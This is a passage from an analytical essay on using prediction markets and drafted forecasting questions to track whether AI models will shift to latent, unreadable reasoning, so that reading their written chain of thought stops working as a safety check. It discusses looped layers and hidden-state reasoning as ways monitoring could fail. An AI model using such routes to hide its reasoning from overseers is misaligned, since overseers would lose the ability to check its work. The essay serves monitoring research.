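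The similar Metaculus question for January 1, 2027 is a useful comparison because its deadline was further away. Its forecast rose from 72% in October 2024 to 98% in November 2025, while the approaching deadline alone would have raised it to only 84%. Most of the rise came by February 2025, when the forecast was already 90%. Real news in favor of transformers could have caused this early rise, but only 16 people had made forecasts by then, and Metaculus's weighting would have given the newest three about 41% of the total weight.

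By November 2025, Metaculus also, oddly, gave transformers a lower chance of staying ahead for four more weeks (94%) than of leading 14 months later (98%). The criteria differ, since the second question is about most benchmarks, but a group that treated the remaining 6% as the risk of an imminent shift would have been misled.

Manifold's version of the wager, by contrast, rose less than the passing of time alone would explain. It went from 56% in August 2025 to 64% in April 2026, when time alone would have taken it to about 74%. Qwen3.5 came out in that period, so traders may have been reacting to hybrids. Anyone who follows a long question can draw the no-news curve when they first see the forecast and pay attention only to movements away from it.

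### Roger's nearer questions

Fabien Roger's main question in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts* is about AI that speeds up AI progress 30-fold, which might take decades to arrive. Roger therefore adds two questions that "will probably resolve sooner", applying the same definition of "primarily using text" to weaker systems. The first is about the first AI to solve, using one submission per problem, 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a 2021 collection of programming problems. The second is about the first AI to reliably pass a two-hour Turing test judged by AI experts trying to unmask it.

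Roger's approach has an advantage over using a calendar date. If AI progress speeds up, a question about the year 2030 may resolve after the systems that matter have arrived, while a question about a level of ability will probably resolve before they do.

Two Manifold questions had not resolved in late 2025, and both stay open until 2100. *Will the first AI to achieve 90% accuracy at interview APPS problems* was at 83% on December 18, and *Will the first AI to pass a 2-hour adversarial Turing test* was at 65% on November 2.

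Models have probably already passed the coding threshold, but published scores don't confirm it. In *SEMAG* (2026), Peng, Hou and colleagues report 80.4% on interview-level problems with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists 55.0% for the older GPT-4. The 80.4% comes from the interview-level portion of a 139-problem sample, so its margin of error is more than six points either way. Setups also differ a great deal. Peng and colleagues reached 67.6% on their whole APPS sample, while Wei, Chen and colleagues reached 41.3% with GPT-4o in *ARIADNE* (2026).

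*Web-Bench* (2025) gives 87.2% as the best APPS score, but that figure matches a score on the introductory problems, which are easier. A hurried resolver could easily use this wrong number and think the threshold is within three points.

Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, had reached 97% by September 2026. A current model would very likely pass 90% on APPS, but developers have little reason to test their models on such an old benchmark. Someone could check by running a recent open-weight model on the interview problems, but the resolver would then have to work backward through earlier models to find out which AI passed 90% first.

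Errors in a benchmark can also make a threshold impossible to reach. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had flawed tests that rejected correct answers. If more than 10% of the interview problems in APPS had such tests, a perfect programmer would score below 90%.

The Turing test depends even more on someone being willing to run it, because it requires AI experts, human participants and possibly several rounds. Manifold's *AGI When?*, which resolves to the year an AI can pass a similar test, was still open in May 2026.

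Researchers would also learn little from resolving the coding question now. The first models to cross the threshold were probably reasoning models from 2024 or 2025, which are already known to have written out their thoughts. The target question's probability fell from 56% in May 2025 to 47% in December, but the coding question's was 83% on both October 30 and December 18. With so few traders this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that the coding question was tracking the target question.

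A better version would keep the ability threshold and add a date. For example, the question could apply to the first AI to reach 90% on a named benchmark whose operators still update it. If no AI has reached 90% by January 1, 2028, the question would apply to the leading model on that day. The question writer should also find someone who agrees in advance to run the test.

### Questions at rising scale

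A writer can publish a sequence of questions, each requiring the same design at a larger scale, instead of one distant question. For hybrids, the thresholds might have been 50 billion, 400 billion and 2 trillion weights in an open model. Those questions would have resolved in March 2024, January 2025 and, with Kimi K3, by September 2026.

Each answer changes the probability of the later stages. Suppose 40% of designs that succeed at small scale appear in a competitive open model, and half of those reach a leading company's main product. A small-scale success then implies a 20% chance of deployment (0.4 × 0.5), and appearing in a competitive open model raises that to 50%. A group could also see from the dates that the hybrid design was still spreading but that each step was taking longer, since the three thresholds were met about 3, 13 and 33 months after Mamba.

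The last question in a sequence may be similar to the ones people write now. Timothy Johnson's Manifold market on neuralese is an example because it excludes research models. It was at 70% in a copy from February 2026. A Yes would be excellent evidence of a shift, but the monitoring group would want two or three smaller questions before it.

Oleg Eterevsky's question uses a sequence of dates instead, and resolves as soon as a non-transformer takes first place. The November 2025 copy on Manifold gave a 20% chance of this happening by the end of 2025, 60% by the end of 2026, 63% by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2030. These figures imply a 50% chance for 2026 if it hadn't happened by the end of 2025 (40 of the remaining 80 points), but only a 7.5% chance for 2027 if it hadn't happened by the end of 2026 (3 of 40). Such a sharp drop is hard to explain, and a single question about 2030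 would not have shown it.

Writers can also ask every six months whether the change will happen in the next six months, using the same criteria each time. Every round then starts with the same amount of time left, so the deadline can't explain a difference between rounds' opening forecasts. At the constant rate implied by the 85% on Barnett's question, each round would open with a forecast of about 7% for a takeover. If one opened at 15%, that would mean forecasters had changed their minds or different people were forecasting.

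Repeated questions also produce a record of resolved forecasts within a few years. But somebody has to attract forecasters and find a resolver every six months, and forecasters are likely to lose interest after several questions in a row resolve No. One sensible compromise is to repeat only the question for the next stage in the sequence, and move to the following stage when it resolves Yes.

### The cost of false alarms

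Many designs that work at small scale never succeed at large scale. Researchers proposed dozens of more efficient replacements for standard attention between 2018 and 2023, and by mid-2023 none had displaced it outside a few niches. Even a design that succeeds in a large model may later be dropped. MiniMax's January 2025 hybrid looked like strong evidence for hybrids, but in October the company released MiniMax-M2, which *Beyond Standard LLMs* lists among the models that still use the classic transformer design. A few months later, Qwen3.5 was evidence for hybrids again. A group that changed direction after each of these releases would have done so three times in little more than a year.

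The value of an early signal depends on how often it is wrong and how much a response costs. Suppose ten designs succeed at small scale, four of them appear in competitive open models, and leading companies deploy two. For each deployed design, the group's project is worth 4 units if the project is ready in time. It is worth nothing for the other designs. Each full response costs 1 unit, and the delays are the same as in the lead-time example.

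| When the group responds | Responses | False alarms | Value gained | Cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the small-scale result | 10 | 8 | 8.0 | 10 | −2.0 |
| After the open model | 4 | 2 | 5.7 | 4 | 1.7 |
| After deployment | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2.0 |

If the group acts on the earliest signal, it has plenty of time but prepares for eight designs that nobody deploys. The last signal is never a false alarm, but it always comes too late. The open model is the best of the three signals, even though half of its alarms are false. If a full response cost less than about 0.39 units, though, acting on small-scale results would be best.

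The group can do better by matching the size of its response to the strength of the signal. After each small-scale result, one person could spend a few weeks learning the design and trying out the group's tools on it, which would use 0.1 units. If an open model followed, the group would already have done the four months of learning and would finish in month 27 instead of month 31. It would then keep 87.5% of the value, or 7 units across the two deployed designs. The ten trials would use 1 unit and the four full responses would use 4, leaving 2 units, compared with 1.7 for waiting.

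This advantage disappears if the first question is too easy to satisfy. With 14 or more small-scale successes for the same two deployments, the group would lose more from the trials than it gained, and with 50 it would lose 2 units overall. The first question in a sequence should therefore require more than a promising paper, for example a model with at least a billion weights and a second team that reproduces the result. Waiting for the second team might take a few months, but the group in this example has time because its earliest signal comes 23 months before deployment.

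## Reading probabilities from thinly traded questions

In late October 2025, two of Julian Schulz's markets on Manifold had logically inconsistent prices. A copy of one market from October 30 showed a 34% chance that all leading reasoning models would use latent reasoning by January 1, 2027. A copy of the companion market from October 31 showed a 28% chance that at least one of them would.

If all the leading models reason latently, then at least one does. Every future in which the first market resolves Yes is therefore also one in which the second does, and a forecaster who gives the first a 34% chance has to give the second at least 34%. (A pedant could object that "all" is technically true if there are no leading reasoning models left, but traders were probably not betting on that.)

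Anyone could have profited from these prices without an opinion about AI. A Yes share on "at least one" cost 0.28 mana and a No share on "all" cost 0.66, so the pair cost about 0.94. The Yes share would pay 1 mana if every leading model switched, the No share would pay 1 mana if none did, and both would pay if only some did.

The copies show one trader and a total of 217 mana traded on the "all" market, and three traders and 201 mana on the other. A dollar bought 100 mana when Rasooly and Rozzi studied the site in 2023 and 2024 for *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). At that rate, about two dollars had been traded on each market, so the prices may reflect the views of one or two people.

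| Deadline | At least one, Oct 31 | All, Oct 30 | At least one, Dec 14 | All, Dec 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 14% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| July 2026 | 22% | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| January 2027 | 28% | 34% | 38% | 34% |
| July 2027 | 46% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| January 2028 | 52% | 59% | 54% | 55% |
| July 2028 | 54% | 66% | 57% | 59% |
| January 2029 | 66% | 66% | 66% | 62% |
| July 2029 | 76% | 76% | 76% | 66% |
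| January 2030 | 83% | 83% | 87% | 69% |

The October prices contradicted each other for four of the nine deadlines. By December, Manifold showed seven traders on "at least one", and the January 2027 contradiction had disappeared, but two others remained. On the "all" market, one additional trader and 84 mana of new trades, less than a dollar of play money, had lowered the January 2030 probability by 14 points, changing the apparent long-term outlook for readable reasoning.

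Manifold's *By what date will encoded reasoning via alien reasoning be demonstrated*, another of Schulz's markets, still had only two traders in May 2026. Its probabilities rose by one percentage point with each half-yearly deadline, from 24% for January 2027 to 29% for July 2029. Most likely someone just made each later deadline slightly more probable than the last, without estimating each one separately.

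### Nearly the same proposition at 98% and 64%

Forecasts on better-known questions can differ by more. In November 2025, 20 forecasters on Metaculus collectively gave a 98% chance that transformers would lead on most language benchmarks on January 1, 2027. In April 2026, Manifold's market on the Frankle–Rush wager was at 64%, with 129 traders and about 25,000 mana traded.

The five months between these copies don't explain the gap. It was also 34 points between readings only five weeks apart, with the wager at 56% on Manifold on August 17, 2025, and the other question at 90% on Metaculus on September 21.

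The wording should, if anything, have made Manifold's number higher than Metaculus's, because "Transformer-like" is looser than "transformer". But the two questions have different judges. Metaculus staff resolve theirs, while the Manifold market is meant to follow a bet that two people will settle between themselves. If Manifold's traders were also 98% sure that some descendant of the transformer would lead, they would need to see a 35% chance of a ruling that it wasn't Transformer-like to arrive at 64%. That is a lot of doubt, but it isn't absurd when hybrids are so close to the top.

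Thib's Manifold market, which counts hybrids as transformers, offers a little support for this explanation. On the day the wager market implied a 36% chance that transformers would lose, the probability on Thib's market was only 15% that they would lose their dominance before 2028. Thib's market allows an extra year, but it also requires a loss across most of four fields. It had six traders and 155 mana of trades, so its price is weak evidence.

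Differences in definitions can also make prices look more contradictory than they are. Timothy Johnson's market gave a 70% chance of a leading model thinking in "neuralese" by the end of 2030, according to a February 2026 copy on Manifold with 22 traders. Schulz's market gave an 87% chance of at least one such model a year earlier. Johnson's rules are broader because they count unreadable text, but they require a model that millions of people use, while Schulz accepts one that a company uses only internally.

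Incentives differ as well. Entering 98% on Metaculus ties up no money, but a Manifold trader who buys Yes can't spend that mana elsewhere unless they sell. If a trader could earn a yearly return of r on other bets, and was 98% sure of Yes on April 19, 2026, the most they would pay with 257 days left is

0.98 / (1 + r)^(257/365)

For this to equal 0.64, r has to be 83% a year. At a return of 10%, roughly the long-run average for US stocks, the trader would pay up to 0.92. A skilled user might sometimes grow a small play-money balance by 83% a year, but discounting alone is a poor explanation for the whole gap.

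### What it costs to correct a price

A price can also stay wrong because correcting it takes a lot of money for a small gain. The standard way to calculate this comes from Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*. Hanson wanted a market that would work even with a single trader, so an automated market maker sets the price. If it has sold Y Yes shares and N No shares, the total that traders have paid is, apart from a constant,

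C = b ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

and the price of Yes is

p = e^(Y/b) / (e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price. While a trader buys only Yes shares, N stays fixed and C equals N − b ln(1 − p). Moving the price from p to p′ therefore costs

b ln((1 − p) / (1 − p′))

With b = 100, a trader who moves the probability from 64% to 98% pays 100 × ln(0.36 / 0.02), or about 289, and receives about 332 shares. They gain 43 if the answer is Yes and lose all 289 if it is No, so a trader who believes the probability is 98% expects to gain about 36. Their expected return falls from 53% on the first share to zero on the last. A trader who could earn 10% a year elsewhere would stop buying at about 92%, and one who disliked risk would stop sooner.

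The same rule helps explain why the October contradiction survived. If both of Schulz's markets had used it with b = 100, a trader could have bought 14 shares in each before the two January 2027 prices met at 31%. The guaranteed profit would have been 0.42 mana, less than half a cent.

Manifold actually uses the rule described earlier, which keeps y × n constant for a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares. Rasooly and Rozzi explain that markets opening at a price other than 50% use a weighted version, y^w × n^(1−w), with w fixed at the opening. The April copy of the wager market shows 3,600 mana of liquidity. If that corresponds to a pool that began with 3,600 shares of each kind, and no other user has a standing order, the cost of moving the price from 64% to 98% is

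3,600 × (√(0.98/0.02) − √(0.64/0.36)) = 3,600 × (7 − 1.33) ≈ 20,400 mana

That is about four-fifths of the question's total trading volume, for an expected gain of about 1,700 mana. A new user who spent their whole starting balance of 1,000 mana would raise the price only to 72%. Even a confident trader could reasonably decide not to trade. Under the same assumptions, the rise from 56% to 64% would have cost about 740 mana, so one person could have caused all of it.

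On Polymarket, the cost of correcting a price depends on the offers other traders have left in the order book. When the best offers to buy and to sell are more than 10 cents apart, Polymarket displays the price of the last trade instead of the midpoint, and on a thinly traded question that trade could be weeks old.

### What studies of thin markets have found

Rasooly and Rozzi tested how long an uninformed bet distorts a price. Between December 2023 and April 2024, they randomly assigned 817 Manifold markets to three groups. They bet Yes in one group until the price had risen by five points, bet No in another until it had fallen by five, and left the third alone. This opened a ten-point gap between the Yes and No groups, which would have closed if other traders had fully corrected for the bets.

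The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Traders closed 33% of the gap within a week in markets with an above-median number of traders, and 17% in the others. They closed 47% when the question also appeared on Metaculus and 23% when it didn't, though that difference could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.096). A smaller follow-up with real money gave broadly similar results.

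The study excluded markets with fewer than ten traders, which would have ruled out all of Schulz's. It also excluded markets resolving after 2025, because very long-term markets are less typical of other platforms. Rasooly and Rozzi concede that these long-term markets may be relatively easy to manipulate. The effects on questions about AI paradigms could therefore be larger.

The wager market looks better than most markets in this sample. It has 129 traders, compared with an average of 27, and there is a nearly identical question on Metaculus. Moving its price five points would cost about 570 mana, while the experiment excluded markets where this cost more than 200. But recent activity seems to matter at least as much. Traders closed about half the gap within a week in markets with high volume over the previous 24 hours, but only a fifth of it in the others. In eight months, the wager market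 gained three traders and about 2,000 mana of volume, or 8 mana of volume a day. Most of its traders have probably not looked at it for a long time.

Prices on long-dated contracts are also biased toward 50%. At a price of 80%, a Yes share ties up 80 cents and a No share only 20, so waiting costs more for people who bet on the more likely outcome. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (Maresca, 2026) describes a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of 1,787 markets on the exchange Intrade. With more than 100 days left, prices of 20% and 80% were off by 4.7 to 10.9 points.

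Maresca then measured the effect in 400 simulated markets, each with ten AI traders based on GPT-5.2. The traders saw equally good evidence about an event with a true probability of 5% or 95%, but the event was four days away in half the markets and two years away in the other half. The longer wait added only 0.72 points of error. AI traders may be more rational than people, so this is better evidence about discounting itself than about all the sources of error in long markets.

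A much larger body of data comes from Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, who analyzed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Le fitted the equation

ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + s × ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the price and P is how often contracts at that price resolved Yes. If a is zero, a slope s above 1 means that prices were too close to 50%. On Kalshi the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month before. Setting a to zero and applying 1.32 to the wager's 64% gives 68%. For political contracts more than a month from closing, the slope was 1.73, which would give 73%. Turning 64% into 98% would take a slope of 6.8, far above any in Le's results. More money doesn't reliably remove the bias either, since large trades on Kalshi's political markets had prices even closer to 50% than small ones.

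Metaculus avoids the problem of locked-up money, but few people have forecast this question there. Its forecast was 72% with 13 forecasters in October 2024, 90% with 16 in September 2025, and 98% with 20 in November 2025. Its median gives recent forecasts more weight, so the newest five of 20 forecasts carry 54% of the total. The four people who joined that autumn and one other recent forecaster could have produced the 98% by themselves.

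None of these effects alone comes close to 34 points. Most likely, Manifold's traders are unsure how the bettors will treat hybrids, few people have had a reason to revisit the price, and a handful of confident newcomers pushed up the Metaculus forecast. The 98% is probably closer to the chance that some kind of transformer leads, but it is less reliable than two digits suggest.

### Whether better incentives would help

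A sponsor can pay people to correct a price. The forum post *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* argues that the subsidy parameter, b, should reflect how important a question is. A trader who believes the probability is 98% would expect to earn $100 by moving the price from 64% to 98% if b were about $278. If the market opened at 50%, the sponsor could lose at most b ln 2, or $193. That is a small amount for a research budget, but the trader would have to risk about $800 for an expected profit of $100.

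A subsidy also pays people for guessing how an ambiguous question will resolve, so it is best to clarify the wording before adding one. It can also give traders odd motives. One commenter on the wager market said there were "strong principled reasons" for the price to stay at 50% for the next 24 hours, then mentioned that a subsidy was being phased in.

Combining the markets for Schulz's questions would help more than adding money to them. Moshrefi, Rana and Viswanath (2026) point out in *LOPMM* that separate market makers for related events can quote contradictory prices and pay for the same information repeatedly. They replayed trades on combined bets from 83 basketball games. Independent market makers lost $174,050, while a linked design earned $31. Schulz could get the same benefit by running one market per deadline with three outcomes: none, some but not all, or all of the leading models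 use latent reasoning. The chance of "at least one" would be the sum of the last two, so it could never be lower than the chance of "all". With b = 100, the sponsor's maximum loss would be 110 (b ln 3), compared with 139 for two separate markets.

Paid panels are another option. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes DAGGRE, a forecasting project on foreign events that ran from 2011 to 2013. It had about 300 users a month and 100 questions at a time. It paid its users a total of $3,000 a month, or about $30 per question, without rewarding accuracy.

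A panel's main advantage is that a group can ask it about each part of a question separately. For the wager, the group could ask how likely the leading model is to use full attention, to be a hybrid or to have no attention at all, and then how likely the bettors are to accept each. If the answers were 60%, 37% and 3%, and the chances of acceptance were 100%, 60% and 0%, the chance of Yes would be 82%. The group would also know that most of the uncertainty concerned a ruling on hybrids, which might not matter to its research. But a small panel can be as erratic as a thin market. In the extinction study by McCaslin and colleagues, for example, one rater dominated an average.

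Shorter contracts tie up money for less time. A trader who is 98% sure of an outcome and could earn 10% a year elsewhere would pay up to 89 cents for a share that resolves in a year, and 96 cents for one that resolves in three months. But each additional deadline divides the traders and money further, which *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) calls "liquidity fragmentation". Schulz's "all" market spread 825 mana of liquidity over nine dates, and using only two or three dates would probably have produced better prices.

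Paying interest on open positions is one way to keep using long contracts. According to Maresca, Kalshi pays 3.25% and Polymarket 4%. Maresca's simulation suggests that interest recovers about 83% of the accuracy lost to a long wait. In the simulated two-year markets, interest raised the share of wealth that traders committed from 17% to 62%. This is encouraging, but nobody has yet measured the effect on real markets.

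Pooling prices from several platforms doesn't work well for the wager, although it is often sensible because one site's mistakes may cancel another's. The two sites have different judges, so the pooled figure doesn't correspond to a question anyone asked. It also depends on the formula. The plain average of 98% and 64% is 81%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds, which gives more weight to confident forecasts, produces 90%. A group should pool only copies of a question from about the same date, after checking that their criteria would classify a hybrid in the same way.

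### AI forecasters as extra traders

AI systems can supply a forecast when there is no crowd to provide one. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten described asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of respiratory infections in the US would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 in credits and came out at 7%. A rival system from the startup Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on the interpretation of the question.

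AI forecasters have done well in 2026, but slightly less well than the best people. Humans took the top two places in the spring Metaculus Cup, a tournament of about 50 questions, and Preseen's system came third. On Metaculus's skill scale, the essay estimated the best AI systems at around 31 in July, against 36 for professional forecasters, and predicted that they would catch up in about six months. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which combines Metaculus's quarterly contests between professionals and bots with other analyses, also finds that the professionals are ahead.

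Busy markets have done better still. Dai and colleagues compared market prices with language models' forecasts on the 293 Polymarket questions in their study of indicators, using the Brier score, the average squared error of a probability. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Market prices scored 0.116 and the best model 0.195. But the team had selected questions with plenty of trading, so the result supports trusting a liquid market over a model but is weak evidence about a market with two traders.

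Comparisons with people can also hold AI models to too high a standard. A reader of Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that it compared a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A group deciding whether to consult an AI about one of Schulz's markets would compare it with one or two anonymous traders, which is a much lower bar.

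A bigger concern is the lack of a track record on questions this unusual. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, the two AI systems gave a US–China treaty to slow down AI probabilities of 1% and 2.2%. The essay's author didn't accept these numbers, partly because AI experts had previously done better than superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. The systems' agreement isn't strong evidence either, since they may have retrieved the same pages and been trained on the same data.

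AI forecasters are therefore most useful for finding faults in a question. For $80, a group could run ten forecasts with slightly different definitions of "Transformer-like" and see how much the answer changes. It could also ask the "all" and "at least one" versions of a question together to catch contradictions. The group should tell the system not to look up existing market prices. Otherwise the AI may repeat the thin market's price, and the group would mistake this for independent confirmation.

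### Checks before citing a price

Most of these checks take a few minutes and need only the question's page:

1. Record the date of the copy, the number of people and, for a market, the total volume. With fewer than ten traders, describe the price as the opinion of a few people.
2. Look for recent activity. An old market can have over a hundred traders and almost no trading.
3. Estimate what a five-point move would cost. If it is less than the price of lunch, ignore small changes.
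4. Compare the price with logically related ones. A later deadline can't have a lower probability under the same criteria, and "all" can't be likelier than "at least one".
5. Find the nearest equivalent on another platform, from about the same date, and work out who resolves each question and how they would treat a hybrid.
6. If the price has moved, check how many people joined in the meantime and how much of the change the approaching deadline would explain.

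To cite the wager fairly, a writer would need to report that on April 19, 2026, 129 traders on a play-money site, few of them recently active, put the chance of a "Transformer-like" model leading in January 2027 at 64%, with no agreed rule for hybrids. If the sentence has no room for those details, the 64% figure probably doesn't belong in it.

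## A worked set of questions, tested on past models

The three drafts below are original examples for the monitoring group, and no platform hosts them. The group wants to forecast whether, by the end of 2030, reading the leading models' written reasoning will have stopped being an adequate safety check, and it puts the probability of this at 40%. This question is slightly broader than whether models still reason in words, because monitoring can also fail when a model needs to write very little.

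The group plans to open its questions in January 2027. It first tests each question by pretending it opened on January 1, 2024, and working out when it would have resolved Yes. This takes an afternoon and exposes problems that are hard to see from the wording alone.

### The first drafts

| Part | Architecture | Latent reasoning | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | Will a very large open-weight model drop full attention from most of its layers? | Will a large open-weight model reuse its layers to reason in hidden states? | Will later training alone produce the best open-weight model? |
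| Definition | Fewer than half of the layers that mix tokens can reach every earlier token | At least one layer processes the same token more than once before the model writes the next one | The model starts from the same pre-trained weights as a model released earlier |
| Eligible models | Open weights, at least 400 billion | Open weights, at least 25 billion | First among open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index |
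| Evidence | The model's published files | The model's published files | A technical report or model card |

The other rules are the same for all three questions. They use the fallback order described earlier, and the second leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, limited to open-weight models. The judges are three researchers from outside the group, who may still answer "not known". The deadline is December 31, 2028, but a question resolves Yes as soon as the judges confirm a qualifying model.

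The training question uses rank because scores on the index aren't comparable over time. Understanding AI gives Kimi K2 Thinking a score of 67 in November 2025, while DeepInfra lists its successor, Kimi K2.6, at 54 in May 2026. The score was lower because Artificial Analysis had changed the scale, not because the newer model was worse.

### What the architecture draft would have returned

The architecture draft would have resolved Yes in January 2025, when MiniMax released MiniMax-Text-01, a 456-billion-weight hybrid that used full attention in only one of every eight layers. Nine months later the company released MiniMax-M2, which uses full attention in all 62 layers, as Raschka confirms in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*.

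In the blog post *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, Sun, MiniMax's head of pre-training, explains the reversal. The hybrid seemed just as good as full attention on the benchmarks of the time and in MiniMax's small-scale tests. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team devised a substitute measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention. But nobody knew whether the measure would still predict real performance in an even larger model, and finding out would have taken a lot of computing power.

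The draft counts a model as soon as a company releases it, even if the company later abandons the design. Whether this was a false alarm also depends on how long the group was prepared to wait. A hybrid, Kimi K3, became the leading open-weight model in July 2026, 18 months after MiniMax-Text-01. A group that started work immediately and ignored M2 would have finished just in time. But in October 2025, the best evidence available was that one of the few companies with experience of very large hybrids had abandoned them.

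The definition also has a flaw with sliding-window attention, where a layer uses only a fixed number of recent tokens. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists 55 sliding-window layers and 11 full-attention layers for Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights from Thinking Machines. Inkling would therefore count as having dropped full attention, although all 66 of its layers use ordinary attention heads.

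The test also supports using the model's own files as evidence. Vultr, a cloud company, describes GLM-5.3 as having 78 layers with "hybrid linear and DeepSeek sparse attention". Raschka lists no linear attention in GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.4, which also have 78 layers, but lists it in a smaller GLM model from August 2026. Vultr may have confused two models, so a resolver who trusted its page could have given the wrong answer.

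### What the latent-reasoning draft would have returned

The latent-reasoning draft would have resolved on November 20, 2026, when Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini, which has 26.4 billion weights and runs its middle 12 layers three times for every token. Nanbeige and Nvidia had already released looped models, but each had only about 4 billion weights. Thinking Machines described its approach as a way to "reach the right answer with fewer tokens" in an announcement quoted by Willison (2026) in *GLM-5.4*.

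This would have been a false alarm for the monitoring group. Inkling 2 Mini has only 24 distinct layers, so even with the loops a token passes through 48, compared with 93 in Kimi K3, which has no loops. Looping gives a small model some of the depth of a large one, and the group's monitor already works on large models.

GLM-5.4, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced three days later, is a harder case. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) describes how Z.ai converted its existing GLM-5 base model to run 28 of the 78 layers a second time, so each token passes through 106 layers, 1.36 times as many as before. The second pass can read what the first pass stored for earlier tokens, but the first can't read what the second stored, so the longest hidden chain is 106 layers, however long the text. If the model uses between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers per token, Redwood Research's rough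 formula gives a depth of about 9,400 steps, which is ordinary for a large open model.

Z.ai tested the loops on a smaller model with 30 billion weights. The looped version scored 30.4% on a math competition, versus 19.2% without loops, and wrote 2% to about 15% fewer tokens across five benchmarks. Z.ai interprets this as reasoning moving from the text into the loops. Maier finds that plausible but notes that the looped version also had about 10% more training, which could explain some of the difference. Even if Z.ai is right, a monitor would still have at least about 85% as much text to read. The draft would not have counted GLM-5.4 yet anyway, because Z.ai has not released the weights.

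The draft also misses a real change, which is more serious than the false alarm. Ward and colleagues found that the time horizon, the length of task a model can do without written reasoning, doubles every 373 days. At that rate it grew almost eightfold between the start of 2024 and the end of 2026. For nearly all of that time, the draft would not have alerted the group to any change. It would also have missed any looping in GPT-6 Astra, whose weights are secret.

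### What the training draft would have returned

The training draft would have resolved Yes by January 2025, just as the group's subject was becoming more important. That month DeepSeek released R1, made by applying reinforcement learning to the base model of its earlier V3. R1 was the best open-weight model at the time, and it wrote out its reasoning in long, mostly readable passages.

The answer would have been the same for several later models. In 2025, Moonshot released two trillion-weight versions of Kimi K2 nine weeks apart, and Understanding AI lists their scores as 50 and 67. Nine weeks is probably too short to pre-train a new model of that size, so most of the gain must have come from later training. TechBriefly (2026) reports that GLM-5.1, a further-trained version of GLM-5, scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ahead of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini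 3.1 Pro.

If the group had asked the question again about the leader in August 2026, the answer would have been No, because Moonshot had pre-trained Kimi K3 from scratch. But codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that Moonshot also trained K3 with reinforcement learning in 51 million sandboxes, which are small isolated computers where the model can practice tasks. The new attention design had saved some of the computing power this required. The draft would therefore have missed a very large investment in reinforcement learning because it came with a new base model. In November, the answer would have changed back to Yes with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot trained further from K3, so the draft's answer depends mostly on companies' release schedules.

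### Revising the wording

| Question | Before | Past result | After | Past result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | An open-weight model with at least 400 billion weights, in which fewer than half of the layers can reach every earlier token | Yes, January 2025 | An open-weight model that ranks first for 30 days in a row, in which more than half of the mixing layers use linear attention, state-space or recurrent designs. Sparse and sliding-window layers count as attention | Yes, about August 26, 2026 |
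| Latent reasoning | An open-weight model with at least 25 billion weights that uses a layer more than once per token | Yes, November 20, 2026 | Any publicly available model with a 50% time horizon of at least 10 minutes without written reasoning, measured by Ward and colleagues' method | No |
| Training method | A leading open-weight model that starts from an earlier model's pre-trained weights | Yes, by January 2025 | A model with at least a billion weights that learned from almost no human text, but beats a text-trained model of the same size and training compute on four of five named reasoning benchmarks | No |

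MiniMax-Text-01 would not have resolved the revised architecture question, because it never led the open-weight models. The question would have remained unresolved while Kimi K2 Thinking led and, in June 2026, while GLM-5.2 led. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* describes GLM-5.2 as the top open model at the time. Kimi K3 would then have met the new definition.

The 30 days should start when the weights become available, because nobody outside Moonshot could check K3's layers before then. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, but promised the weights only by July 27. The revision removes the false alarm but delays the answer by 19 months.

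K3 has already met this definition, so the group needs to change it before opening the question in January 2027. The natural change is to raise the threshold from half of the layers to 90%. That is close to what developers already build, since Raschka lists a model in the Ling 3.0 family with 63 linear-attention layers out of 72, or 87.5%.

The revised latent-reasoning question can be answered without knowing how a model works inside, so it can cover Astra and other closed models. It requires a published test by Redwood Research or another team with access to the same test data. If nobody tests any of the five leading models in the 12 months before the deadline, the answer is "not known", so the group should agree in advance to pay for a test. According to the fitted trend, a threshold of one minute would have produced a Yes around early 2025, when no large public model was known to reuse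 its layers. This suggests the measure can detect growth that the draft question would have missed.

The revised training question is about the connection between human text and readable reasoning. "Almost no human text" means at most 1% of the training tokens, which is enough for a model to learn to read the test questions. Text written by another language model counts as human text if that model learned from people, since otherwise a developer could qualify by training on the outputs of an ordinary model. A second team has to reproduce the result. None of the past models tested here qualifies, so this test can show that the revised wording avoids the earlier false alarms, but not that it would catch a real change.

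### Ranking the questions

The group now gives each revised question a probability (q) and decides what a Yes would do to its 40% estimate for the target (p1). These figures are invented but have some basis:

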